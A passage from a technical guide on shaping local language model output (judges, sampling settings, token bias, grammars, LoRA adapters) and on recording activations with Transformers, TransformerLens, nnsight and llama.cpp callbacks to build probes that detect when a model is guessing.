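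The calculation assumes independent trials drawn from the kind of question she cares about. A hundred repeats of one question bound the failure rate only for that question. If she sets the temperature to zero or fixes the seed, the repeats are nearly identical and count as about one trial. A hundred questions about famous composers don't bound the failure rate for questions about obscure ones. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts designed to make the model fail, however many trials she runs without a failure.

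### Models that judge text

Scoring is easy when the target is a city name. For open-ended answers, people often use a second model as a judge. Some judges are small classifiers built for one task, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which sort messages into safety categories. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and takes up 1.2 GB at 16 bits, so it fits beside the user's main model on a 12 GB card. Neither classifier helps detect a wrong city. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open comes closer because it scores how well a source passage supports an answer, but if the passage is wrong, a faithful answer still gets a high score.

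A general model can also act as the judge if the user prompts it with a yes-or-no question about the answer. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" then give her a graded score, and she can choose the threshold. vLLM's documentation suggests `logprob_token_ids` for this kind of comparison. Inspect's model-graded scorers use the model under test as the judge unless the user names another, so a model that wrongly answers "Leipzig" when asked where the composer studied will probably also grade that answer as correct.

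Judges make mistakes, so the user has to measure them against answers she has labelled by hand. Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It flags 90 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so a third of its alarms are false and the apparent error rate is 13.5% instead of 10%. She can correct the total:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

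You can't tell from the correction which alarms are false. Missed failures also weaken the upper bound on the failure rate that you get from trials without an alarm. If the judge catches 80% of failures, 100 such trials give a bound of 3.7%.

### Prompts and sampling settings

The simplest way to get shorter answers is to put "Answer in one sentence" in the system prompt, the instruction that the chat template places before the conversation. This uses only a few tokens, and it is the baseline that a steering vector has to outperform. The model may not follow the instruction, or may stop following it as the conversation grows. The user can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. llama.cpp does this by default when the last message in a request is from the assistant.

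Much of a reasoning model's output is reasoning. llama.cpp's `--reasoning-budget` option limits the reasoning to a given number of tokens. When they run out, the server inserts a message if the user has supplied one, then ends the reasoning. Older versions could only leave the reasoning unlimited or switch it off.

Sampling settings change how the engine chooses tokens from the model's distribution, but not the distribution itself. At a temperature of zero, the engine always takes the top token. This makes answers more repeatable, but if the top token is the wrong city, the user gets the wrong city every time. Defaults differ between engines. vLLM's sampling parameters default to a temperature of 1.0, no filtering of unlikely tokens, and a maximum of 16 new tokens. That limit cuts longer answers off, usually in mid-sentence, so a user who moves a script from llama.cpp to vLLM's Python interface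 could at first mistake the truncated answers for more concise ones.

For loops, llama.cpp offers a penalty called DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), which is off by default. It lowers the logit of any token that would extend a repeated sequence, by

$$\text{multiplier} \times \text{base}^{\,(\text{length} - \text{allowed length})}$$

where the length is the number of tokens repeated so far. With a multiplier of 0.8 and the default base of 1.75 and allowed length of 2, a repeat of six tokens costs the next one 7.5 points. That divides its odds by about 1,800 at a temperature of 1. The penalty can also damage text that has to repeat itself, such as code or song lyrics. vLLM's `repetition_detection` leaves the choice of tokens alone and stops the generation once a pattern has repeated a set number of times.

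### Token bias and hard bans

A token bias adds a fixed number $b$ to one token's logit at every step. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. A user could shorten answers by applying a positive bias to the token that ends an answer. If that token has a probability of 10% at the end of each sentence, a bias of 2 raises it to 45%. In the middle of a sentence, where the token might have a probability of 0.01%, the same bias raises it to only 0.07%. A bias of 8 would raise that 0.01% to 23%, and many answers would break off after a few words.

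A bias of this kind changes how likely a token is, while a hard ban guarantees that the token won't appear. In llama.cpp, the user bans a token by setting its bias to `false`, which makes its probability zero. The model can still write the same word using other tokens. If the user bans the token for "Certainly", the model can still produce the version with a space in front, which is a different token, or build the word from two smaller pieces. vLLM's `bad_words` works on token sequences, blocking the last token of a word whenever it would complete that word, though other spellings can still get through. vLLM's `allowed_token_ids` does the opposite, banning every token outside a list.

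LM Studio's chat endpoint accepts token biases. Ollama's documented options include temperature, seed and the usual sampling filters, but no token bias.

### Grammars

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are acceptable. Before each token, the engine works out which tokens could continue the text towards an acceptable string and gives all others a probability of zero. In llama.cpp's notation, this rule restricts the answer to four words:

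```
root ::= "Vienna" | "Prague" | "Leipzig" | "unknown"
```

This one allows any run of characters without a line break or closing punctuation, followed by one closing mark:

```
root ::= [^.!?\n]+ [.!?]
```

The second rule always gives the user exactly one sentence, which no system prompt can guarantee. But the sentence can be very long, and it will end early at the full stop in "Dr." or "3.5".

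Most people use a grammar through a JSON schema, which lists the fields that a structured answer must have and their types. llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama all accept one, Ollama through its `format` parameter. The output can still be invalid JSON if generation reaches its token limit before the closing bracket, so a program should check why generation stopped before it reads the fields. Describing the format in the prompt also helps, since the grammar only removes options and doesn't make the model any more likely to fill the fields sensibly.

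A grammar guarantees the format of the output but can hide the model's uncertainty about the content. Suppose the model gives 98.5% to the start of "I'm not sure", 1% to "Vienna" and 0.5% to "Prague". If the grammar allows only cities, the engine picks "Vienna" two times in three, and the user sees a one-word answer with no sign of doubt. Adding "unknown" to the options helps only if the model gives that word some probability. Logging the raw token probabilities whenever a grammar is active is useful because they still show that the two cities had only 1.5% between them.

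### Adapters

An adapter is a small file that changes the model's weights. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and the engine then uses

$$W' = W + s \cdot BA$$

where $s$ is a scale that the user sets. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ hold 131,072 numbers together, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. This makes training affordable on a desktop card for small models, and the file is easy to share. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for.

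An adapter trained on a few hundred terse answers would probably make the user's model terse without any instruction in the prompt. It could also change things she didn't intend, such as how often the model answers "I don't know", because training also picks up other features of the examples. llama.cpp lets her set the adapter's scale for each request, so she can run the same questions at 0, 0.5 and 1 without restarting the server. If accuracy falls along with length, she can use a lower scale or train on better examples.

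## Reading activations from a model loaded in Python

A user needs recordings of her model's activations before she can build a probe or a steering vector. The simplest way to get them is to load the open weights in Python with the Transformers library, which runs the layers as ordinary PyTorch code, so a short script can read the values between layers.

Activations can hold information that open models fail to report when asked about their own state, although asking is easier. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked each one whether anything had changed. The models' answers were no better than chance at distinguishing altered runs from unaltered ones. In two of the models, a simple probe on the same activations was right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. Ferrara tested artificial changes, so a probe might still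 fail to detect a guess about a composer.

### Recording one vector

The script has to load the weights, apply the chat template, run the model, pick a layer and a token position, and save the vector. Transformers can return the residual stream itself:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
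model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="auto")

inputs = tok.apply_chat_template(
    messages, add_generation_prompt=True,
    return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)

vector = out.hidden_states[16][0, -1].float().cpu()
torch.save(vector, "question_001.pt")
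```

`messages` holds the user's question. The `add_generation_prompt` setting appends the marker that opens the model's turn, so position −1 is the last token before the answer begins. The vector there can draw on the whole question through attention, so it is a reasonable place to look for signs that the model is about to guess. The number 16 selects the vector after the sixteenth of 32 layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so it makes sense to save several and compare them.

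The 16-bit weights don't all fit on the user's GPU. With `device_map="auto"`, Transformers puts the remaining layers in main memory. Running the model this way is slow for chatting but tolerable for a few hundred recordings of activations.

She can also record the vectors for an answer by generating it first and then running the question and answer through the model together. Later tokens don't affect earlier vectors, so this single pass gives the same vectors as generation did, apart from rounding.

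### Forward hooks

The `output_hidden_states` option returns the residual stream at every layer but nothing from inside the layers. To read other values, or to read only one layer, the user can attach a forward hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module finishes running. A module is a named part of the model, such as a layer, its MLP or one weight matrix.

```python
saved = []

def keep(module, args, output):
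    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(h[0, -1].float().cpu())

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(keep)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

The code checks for a tuple because some modules return several values. During generation, the hook runs once in prefill and once per decode step, adding one vector to the list each time. If the function returned a tensor, PyTorch would use it in place of the layer's output, so the same mechanism can also steer the model. The last line removes the hook, which would otherwise stay attached and keep adding vectors from later prompts.

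### TransformerLens

Module names differ between model families, so hooks written for Llama may not work on another model. Interpretability libraries solve this with uniform names. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described an early example, Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, which let researchers attach functions to named points in a model to read or replace the values there. Nanda later left Anthropic and wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library with a similar interface.

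The first two versions of TransformerLens contained their own implementation of a language model and translated each supported architecture into it. Adding a new model took a lot of work, and any departure from the original code could introduce a bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains how the April release reversed this design. The new TransformerBridge runs the original Transformers model inside an adapter, which records each module's role in that architecture and places hooks with standard names on the modules. The library supported about two dozen model families in version 2.0 and 48 architectures at the release of 3.0.

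```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    name, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(inputs["input_ids"])
vector = cache["blocks.15.hook_out"][0, -1]
```

This version would run out of memory on the user's graphics card. In April, Larson listed loading across several devices and loading quantised models as still needing documentation and tests. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the bridge accepts a model that Transformers has already loaded, so the user could try passing in a quantised one. She could also start with a smaller model.

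### nnsight

nnsight has no standard names of its own and works with any PyTorch model. The user writes her code inside a block, as if the internal values already existed:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel(name, dispatch=True)
with lm.trace(inputs["input_ids"]):
    vector = lm.model.layers[15].output[0, -1].save()
```

nnsight interleaves this code with the model's forward pass. When a line asks for the output of a layer, the code waits until the model has computed it, receives the real tensor, and can change it before the model continues. The lines therefore have to follow the order of the computation: code that reads layer 20 and then layer 10 asks for a value the model has already passed. Only values marked with `.save()` remain available after the block.

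The same block can run on someone else's hardware with the setting `remote=True`. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) introduced the National Deep Inference Fabric for this purpose, a service that keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share them. In the paper's design, the library turns the user's code into a graph of operations, and the service runs it together with the model and returns the saved values. Researchers can therefore study models with hundreds of billions of parameters from a laptop. However, the prompts leave the user's machine, and the activations come from the service's copy of the model, which may differ from the user's.

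### What each method reaches

| Method | Between layers | Inputs and outputs of modules | Values inside a module | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers' own output | yes | no | no | yes, with unfused attention |
| PyTorch hooks | yes | yes | no | only if the module returns them |
| TransformerLens | yes | yes, under standard names | at points the adapter provides | yes |
| nnsight | yes | yes | yes, through `.source` | if the model's code computes them |

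Ordinary PyTorch hooks attach to modules, so they can't directly read temporary results inside a module's code, such as the attention scores before the softmax. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists hook points for those scores, the attention pattern after the softmax, and the separate queries, keys and values. nnsight's `.source` gives access to the individual operations in a module's code. To detect guessing, the residual stream between layers is enough to start with, and all four methods provide it.

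### How much space the recordings take

Saving one vector per layer takes 262,144 bytes per token (32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes). A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 262 MB, and 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each take 131 GB. Saving only the vectors for the last prompt token of 1,000 questions takes 262 MB, or about 8 MB for a single layer. Converting the numbers to 32 bits, as the scripts above do, doubles these figures.

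Attention patterns take more space still: about 2 GB for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens, across 32 layers with 32 heads each.

Garçon saves only what a researcher requests, and lets her function reduce the data before returning it. To find the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, for example, the function keeps a running top ten and discards everything else. The same approach helps on a home computer. In TransformerLens, `run_with_cache` keeps the activations at every hook point unless the user passes a `names_filter`. A hook can also move each vector to main memory immediately, so that a long recording doesn't fill the graphics card's memory.

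### Errors and how they show

Without the chat template, an instruction-tuned model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. A script that turns the conversation into text before tokenising it can also duplicate the start-of-text token, which is harder to notice. The user can find both problems by decoding the token IDs and reading the resulting text. She can also compare the IDs with those from her llama.cpp server.

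**Padding.** When a script processes several prompts together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding goes on the right, position −1 is a padding token in every prompt but the longest, and a probe trained on these vectors will perform close to chance. Padding on the left fixes this.

In Transformers, a layer's output has an index one higher in `hidden_states` than in `layers`, because entry 0 of `hidden_states` is the embedding. The vector after the sixteenth layer is therefore `hidden_states[16]`, but it is the output of `layers[15]`. TransformerLens has it under both `blocks.15.hook_out` and `blocks.16.hook_in`. A user who trains a probe on `hidden_states[16]` and then hooks the output of `layers[16]` reads the next layer's vector. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the probe gets slightly worse instead of failing. A user can find the error by recording the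 same vector with two methods and checking that the numbers are equal. In Llama models, this check fails for the last layer even when the numbering is right, because Transformers applies the final normalisation to the last entry of `hidden_states`.

The TransformerLens page on hook names describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the output of the attention module. The residual stream after attention is that output plus the vector that entered the layer. In a Llama model, `blocks.{i}.ln2.hook_in`, the input of the second normalisation, is the residual stream after attention, so comparing its recording with the one from `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` shows which of the two the hook returned.

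**Processed weights.** Older versions of TransformerLens changed the weights on loading to simplify some analyses. They merged each normalisation's learned scale into the next matrix and subtracted the average from what each layer adds to the residual stream. These changes don't affect the model's next-token probabilities, so they can't be detected from its output, but the recorded vectors can differ from those of the original model. The bridge doesn't change the weights unless the script calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The migration guide's full example includes that call, so anyone who copies the example gets processed weights.

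**Missing attention patterns.** Like vLLM, Transformers uses fused attention kernels by default for many models. Requesting attention weights then produces a warning, an error or an empty field, depending on the version. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` makes it compute the full table of weights, which uses more memory and changes the rounding slightly.

**Overflow.** The 16-bit format float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504, and some models' activations exceed that. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), Gemma-3-4B in float16 returned NaN for every vector from the middle of the model onwards. The bfloat16 format avoids the problem because it covers a far larger range, also in 16 bits.

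### When the Python copy is not the model in use

Even without these errors, a recording can come from the wrong model, as when a user chats with a 4-bit GGUF file in llama.cpp but her script loads 16-bit weights in Transformers.

In February 2026, *Quote*, an engine that can force chosen tokens into a model's output, did not expose activations. After each generation, its developers therefore ran the finished text, including the forced tokens, through a separate Transformers copy of Llama-3.1-8B. They passed the layer 16 activations to a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions called features, many of which people can label. They said the copy's activations might not match the engine's because the copy was a slightly different version.

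Replaying the text was sound for their purpose because the text included the forced tokens. It would not have worked if the engine had changed activations directly, for instance with a steering vector, since the text alone doesn't reproduce that change. They did not measure how far the two copies differed.

Khatri ran three models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 to measure the rounding differences that remain between copies with identical weights. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved an activation vector by about 1% of its length. In float16, which stores numbers more precisely, the change was about eight times smaller. At the last prompt token, only 0.076% of the probes' predictions changed between configurations.

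The generated text was less stable. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token the text had diverged for a quarter of them. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of probe verdicts changed. Comparing activations from two separately generated answers therefore mixes the effects of rounding with those of different wording. Generating the answer once, in the user's own engine, and replaying exactly those tokens in Python avoids the differences in wording.

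### What quantisation does to activations

Quantisation moves the vectors much further than batch size does. *DECK* (2026) compares the last-layer vectors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format often used in Python. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.98. For two vectors of equal length, that means a distance of

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.98} = 0.2$$

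or 20% of their length. Even so, a probe for wrong answers gave about the same result on both copies. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also work when trained directly on 4-bit models, with nearly perfect scores on one dataset. Scores that high probably owe something to the dataset, but they do show that a user can record and train on a quantised copy.

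A steering vector or a probe often starts from a direction, the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared such directions across precisions and pointed out that two estimates from different examples never match perfectly, even within one model. If each group has $n$ examples, the vectors have $d$ numbers, and $\rho$ is the distance between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups, then directions from two halves of the data have an expected cosine of about

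$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

For Varshney's test on a small Qwen model, with $n = 89$, $\rho = 61.3$ and $d = 1{,}536$, this gives 0.982. The cosine between the 16-bit and 8-bit directions was 0.9999, so he detected no change. Between the 16-bit and 4-bit directions it was 0.965, while directions computed from two halves of the data in the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, with a spread of 0.005. The direction had therefore rotated by more than sampling noise explains. He simulated the quantisation, so a GGUF file might behave somewhat differently.

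A probe can also keep ranking examples correctly while its alarm threshold becomes wrong. Varshney summarises an earlier study that ran 840 tests of probes under quantisation. The typical loss in ranking quality was below 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But in data he constructed, shifting all scores by a constant left the ranking unchanged and cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, close to chance. Anyone who moves a probe from a 16-bit to a 4-bit copy of a model should at least reset the threshold using examples from the 4-bit copy.

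Individual features of a sparse autoencoder seem more fragile. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) fed the same text to the original and quantised versions of Gemma-2-2B and used the same autoencoder on both. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Features that survived |
|---|---|
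| 8 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 81.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% |

Features with high peak activity survived far more often than weak ones. Duan used a crude rounding scheme with one scale for each output of a matrix, while GGUF formats use a scale for every small group of weights, so a real 4-bit file probably does less damage. He also reports that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, improved at 7 bits while almost a fifth of the features degraded. An unusual set-up may explain the improvement, because the original model's perplexity was very high for a model of this kind, at 459 in his main set-up and 46 in a second one. The survival rates don't depend on the perplexity measurement, but an unusual set-up could have affected the activations too.

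### Comparing the two copies

llama.cpp doesn't return activations through its server, but it does return token probabilities. The user can compare these with the probabilities from her Python copy. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

It is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured it between 16-bit models and GGUF files made from them. For Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, they found these values:

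| GGUF type | TVD from the 16-bit model | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.021 | 0.65% | 32.3% |
| Q6_K | 0.034 | 0.78% | 32.2% |
| Q4_K | 0.055 | 2.48% | 32.2% |
| Q4_0 | 0.221 | 2.94% | 32.1% |
| Q2_K | 0.258 | 9.87% | 31.2% |

The 16-bit model scored 32.1%, so accuracy hardly reflects the change. The two 4-bit types use nearly the same amount of memory, but Q4_0 is four times as far from the original as Q4_K, which stores some sensitive weights at higher precision. The distance for Q4_K also varied by model, from 0.015 for Mistral-7B to 0.143 for the European model Teuken-7B.

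To run the test at home, the user can have the llama.cpp server answer 50 of her own questions, with `n_probs` set to 100 and `post_sampling_probs` off, and save the token IDs and raw probabilities. In Python, she runs each question and answer through the model in one pass and applies a softmax to the logits at every position, at a temperature of 1. If the answers average 40 tokens, she gets 2,000 pairs of distributions. In each pair, she matches the tokens in the server's list and merges all the others into a single option. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging options can't increase the distance, so her result is a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions.

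Suppose that at the city name the server gives 14% to "Vienna", 12% to "Prague", 11% to "Leipzig" and 63% to everything else, while the Python copy gives 12%, 13%, 11% and 64%. The distance is half of (0.02 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01), or 0.02. The difference is small, but the top token is "Vienna" on the server and "Prague" in the Python copy.

This is why the share of matching top tokens is a poor measure by itself. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a condition under which the top token is certain to stay the same. If $m$ is the gap between the two highest probabilities in $P$, the condition is

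$$\sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i} < \frac{m^2}{2}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. When "Vienna" has a probability of 93% and the next city 2%, the top token cannot change unless the divergence exceeds 0.41. With 14% and 12%, the limit is only 0.0002, and the example above exceeds it with a divergence of about 0.002. The copies will therefore disagree mostly on questions where the model is unsure, which are the ones the user wants to study.

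To get a baseline, she also passes the same tokens through the Python copy twice, once alone and once in a batch with other prompts. If that gives an average distance of 0.005 and the comparison with the server gives 0.05, the difference fits what Qamar and colleagues measured for a Q4_K file of Llama-3.1-8B. An average of 0.4 in the server comparison would suggest a different cause, such as a wrong template or a base model in place of the instruction-tuned one. A large distance at the first answer token of every question suggests that the template is wrong.

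If quantisation is the cause, she can bring the copies closer together by loading the served model's GGUF file in Transformers, which supports many GGUF files and converts the rounded weights back to a higher precision. The Python copy then has the same weight values as the served model, but it needs at least 16 GB of memory again. Loading the Python model in NF4 would save memory but wouldn't bring the copies closer together, because NF4 rounds the weights differently from GGUF.

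If the distance is small, a probe trained in Python will probably transfer, but different activations can produce the same probabilities, as they do with processed weights. She should test the probe on activations from llama.cpp itself before relying on it in her chat program.

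## Reading activations in llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX

llama.cpp can supply activations from the same GGUF file that the user chats with, so she doesn't have to trust that a Python copy matches it. Its server has no option for this. She has to run one of the project's example programs or write a short program herself.

### The graph and the evaluation callback

Before each pass through the model, llama.cpp builds a graph, a list of the operations to run and the data each one needs. Every operation produces a tensor, and the model code gives most tensors a name and a layer number. In a Llama model, `l_out-15` is the residual stream after the sixteenth layer, because the numbering starts at 0. The same vector is `hidden_states[16]` in Transformers. Each model family has its own graph code, so names can differ. For example, the *gemma embedding* code rescales the token embeddings before the first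 layer, a step Llama models don't have, and names the result `inp_scaled`.

The llama.cpp scheduler runs the graph on the GPU or the CPU. A program can give the scheduler an evaluation callback, a function with an argument called `ask`. Before computing a tensor, the scheduler calls this function with `ask` set to true, and the function returns true if the program needs that tensor. If it returns false, the scheduler checks the following tensors in the same way until the function returns true. The scheduler then computes everything up to and including that tensor together and calls the function again, with `ask` set to false and the finished tensor attached, so that the function can copy the values.

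If the second call returns false, the scheduler cancels the remaining operations. A user who needs only layer 16 of 32 can stop there and save up to half the computation, but the logits will be meaningless.

### Printing tensors from the command line

llama.cpp's example program for the callback is `llama-eval-callback`. The user gives it a model and a prompt:

```
llama-eval-callback -m model.gguf -p "hello" -ngl 33
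```

The last option puts up to 33 layers on the GPU. The program prints an entry for every operation. llama.cpp's guide shows sample output for Phi-2, a small model. In it, the entry for the tensor `wqkv-0` lists the operation (`MUL_MAT`, a matrix multiplication), the names and dimensions of its two inputs, the dimensions of the result and the first three values.

The engine computed this tensor by multiplying the first layer's normalised vector, `attn_norm-0`, by a weight matrix. The result contains 7,680 numbers, the query, key and value for one token, and the entry lists its dimensions as `{7680, 1, 1, 1}`. llama.cpp lists dimensions in the opposite order to PyTorch, so the length of the vector comes first and the number of tokens second.

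Tensor names can repeat. In the same sample, `Qcur-0` appears first as the plain query and again after the engine rotates it to encode the token's position. A program that saves every tensor called `Qcur-0` would mix the two.

`llama-eval-callback` prints everything, and the graph in the sample has 1,225 operations. A newer program, `llama-debug`, can filter the output:

```
llama-debug -m model.gguf -p "Where did this composer study?" \
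  --verbose --tensor-filter 'l_out-15$'
```

The program prints no tensors without `--verbose`, according to llama.cpp's guide to it. The filter is a regular expression that llama.cpp's *debug.h* matches from the start of the tensor name, so `l_out-1` matches eleven layers (1 and 10 to 19) and `out-15` matches none. A dollar sign marks the end of the name, so `l_out-1$` matches only layer 1.

Even with the filter, the printing code in llama.cpp's *debug.cpp* shows only the first three and last three of the vector's 4,096 numbers, and the sum of the whole tensor. That is enough to see whether two runs differ or whether a layer has produced NaN, but not enough to train a probe. Because the program accepts llama.cpp's standard options, the user can also apply a control vector and confirm that it has changed the residual stream.

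The filter doesn't make the program faster either, because the callback in that file returns true for every `ask`, copies each tensor off the GPU, and applies the filter only when it prints. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one layer produces roughly 90,000 numbers per token, counting the queries, keys, values and the wide vectors inside the MLP. At 4 bytes each and over 32 layers, this is about 12 MB per token, or 6 GB for a prompt of 500 tokens. The residual stream after one layer takes 8 MB for the same prompt. Stopping after each operation also rules out fused kernels, so the program runs more slowly and the rounding can change slightly.

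### Saving a whole vector

To save a vector in full, the user needs a callback of her own. The shortest way is to edit llama.cpp's *eval-callback.cpp*, an 80-line file, and compile it again. This function saves the vector for the last token of the prompt:

```cpp
static bool save_layer(ggml_tensor * t, bool ask, void * user_data) {
    if (ask) {
        return strcmp(t->name, "l_out-15") == 0;
    }
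    std::vector<float> v(t->ne[0]);
    size_t last = (t->ne[1] - 1) * t->nb[1];
    ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, v.data(), last, v.size() * sizeof(float));
    fwrite(v.data(), sizeof(float), v.size(), (FILE *) user_data);
    return true;
}
```

In the main function, she opens a file for writing and replaces the two lines that set the callback:

```cpp
params.cb_eval = save_layer;
params.cb_eval_user_data = file;
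```

The scheduler now stops once per pass, and the function copies 16 KB. In Python, `numpy.fromfile` with the type `float32` reads the result.

The example also switches off warm-up, an empty run that llama.cpp does by default after loading a model. With warm-up on, the first vector a program saved would come from that run.

Using the chat template requires one more change. Both example programs split the prompt into tokens with a function that, by default, treats the template's special markers as ordinary text. The marker that opens the model's turn is then split into several tokens instead of one and no longer works as a marker. In *eval-callback.cpp*, adding `true` as a fourth argument to `common_tokenize` fixes this. `llama-debug` prints each token with its number. In llama.cpp's sample run, for example, "Hello, my name is" becomes five tokens, starting with `Hello(9707)`. The user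 can compare this list with the one from her server's `/tokenize` endpoint.

The default physical batch size is 512 tokens, according to Debian, so a 1,200-token prompt takes three passes and the function above writes three vectors, of which she wants the last. She can raise the limit with `--ubatch-size`, but this uses more memory.

Before llama.cpp finishes the final layer, it drops the tokens whose logits nobody requested, so `l_out-31` normally has a single row, for the last token, however long the prompt is.

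The example makes one pass over the prompt and exits without generating anything. To record the activations for an answer, the user appends the answer to the prompt and saves every row instead of only the last. Looping over a thousand questions inside the program avoids loading the 4.9 GB of weights a thousand times. The loop has to clear the KV cache between questions with `llama_memory_clear`, or the model will process each question as a continuation of the one before.

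To check the result, she can run the same prompt in Transformers and compute the cosine similarity between the saved vector and `hidden_states` 15, 16 and 17. Quantisation prevents an exact match, but 16 should score highest. If all three similarities are low, the prompts probably differ.

A programmer can set the same callback in the server's source code to record live conversations. Reused prompts leave gaps in the recording, and the server may process several conversations in one batch. Starting the server with `--parallel 1` and setting `cache_prompt` to false avoids both problems. Programs in other languages can call llama.cpp through bindings such as llama-crab-sys, a Rust package that covers its low-level functions. Using that package still requires handling raw memory, so it isn't much easier than C++.

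### Embeddings and the importance matrix

llama.cpp has two other outputs that look like activation logs. The first is the embeddings output, which people mostly use for search, with models trained to turn a text into one vector. It also works on a chat model. With the options `--embedding` and `--save-logits`, `llama-debug` writes one full vector per token to a file, or a single vector for the whole text if pooling is on, as llama.cpp's *debug.cpp* in the examples folder shows.

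These vectors are real activations, and you can get them without writing C++. But they come only from the end of the model, after the final normalisation, where they mostly serve to predict the next token. Signs of a coming error may be clearer in the middle layers. llama.cpp also rescales each vector to length 1 by default, which discards its original length, but `--embd-normalize -1` turns this off.

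A newer llama.cpp output provides hidden states without the final normalisation. llama.cpp passes these vectors to the part of some models that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. They don't give access to the middle layers either. llama.cpp renamed them from "pre-norm" to "nextn" in June 2026, but llama-cpp-4, another Rust binding, still uses the older name.

Since April 2026, `llama-debug` no longer prints the inner tensors when run with `--save-logits`, so people following older instructions may not get the output they expect. The llama.cpp change *examples : disable cb_eval callback for --save-logits* removed the printout because the scripts that use the option rarely need it. Users now have to run the program twice to get both the saved logits and the printed tensors.

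The second output is the importance matrix. llama.cpp's tool `llama-imatrix` runs a model over a text file and measures which weights matter most, so that quantisation can round those more carefully. It uses the evaluation callback to look at the input of each weight matrix. For position $j$ in that input, over $n$ tokens, it computes in essence

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{t,j}^2$$

A matrix with 4,096 inputs therefore gets 4,096 averages, however long the text is. Squaring removes the sign, and averaging discards the values for individual tokens. If a number is +2 when the model has learned the answer to a question and −2 when it hasn't, its entry is 4 either way. Most probes and steering vectors depend on this kind of difference.

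### Llama.MIA and candle-mi

Before llama.cpp had a callback for reading activations, people had to modify its code to get them. *Llama.MIA* (December 2023), a modified copy of llama.cpp, let researchers save a tensor with `--save l_out-14` and a file name, then put the values back into a later run at chosen token positions with `--patch`. Other options drew attention maps or set the output of chosen attention heads to zero, to test whether a behaviour depended on those heads.

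It ran only on the CPU, and its developer had tested it only with Llama 2. A copy from 2023 also lacks the graph code for later model families, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2024, llama.cpp added its own callback, which replaced the older tool's reading functions and works with current models and on GPUs. llama.cpp has no ready-made options for patching or switching off attention heads, so users who want those have to write them or use a Python library.

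candle-mi is a newer alternative, written in Rust. It doesn't build on llama.cpp. It has its own code for each supported architecture, with named hook points like those in TransformerLens. A typing error in a hook name stops the program from compiling, whereas a wrong tensor name in llama.cpp just produces an empty file. Version 0.1.14, current in July 2026, supports Llama 1 to 3, Mistral, several generations of Qwen, Phi-3 and Phi-4, the first two generations of Gemma, and StarCoder2. It also covers RWKV, a family of recurrent models that most such tools ignore. The project is active, but its interface may still change between minor versions.

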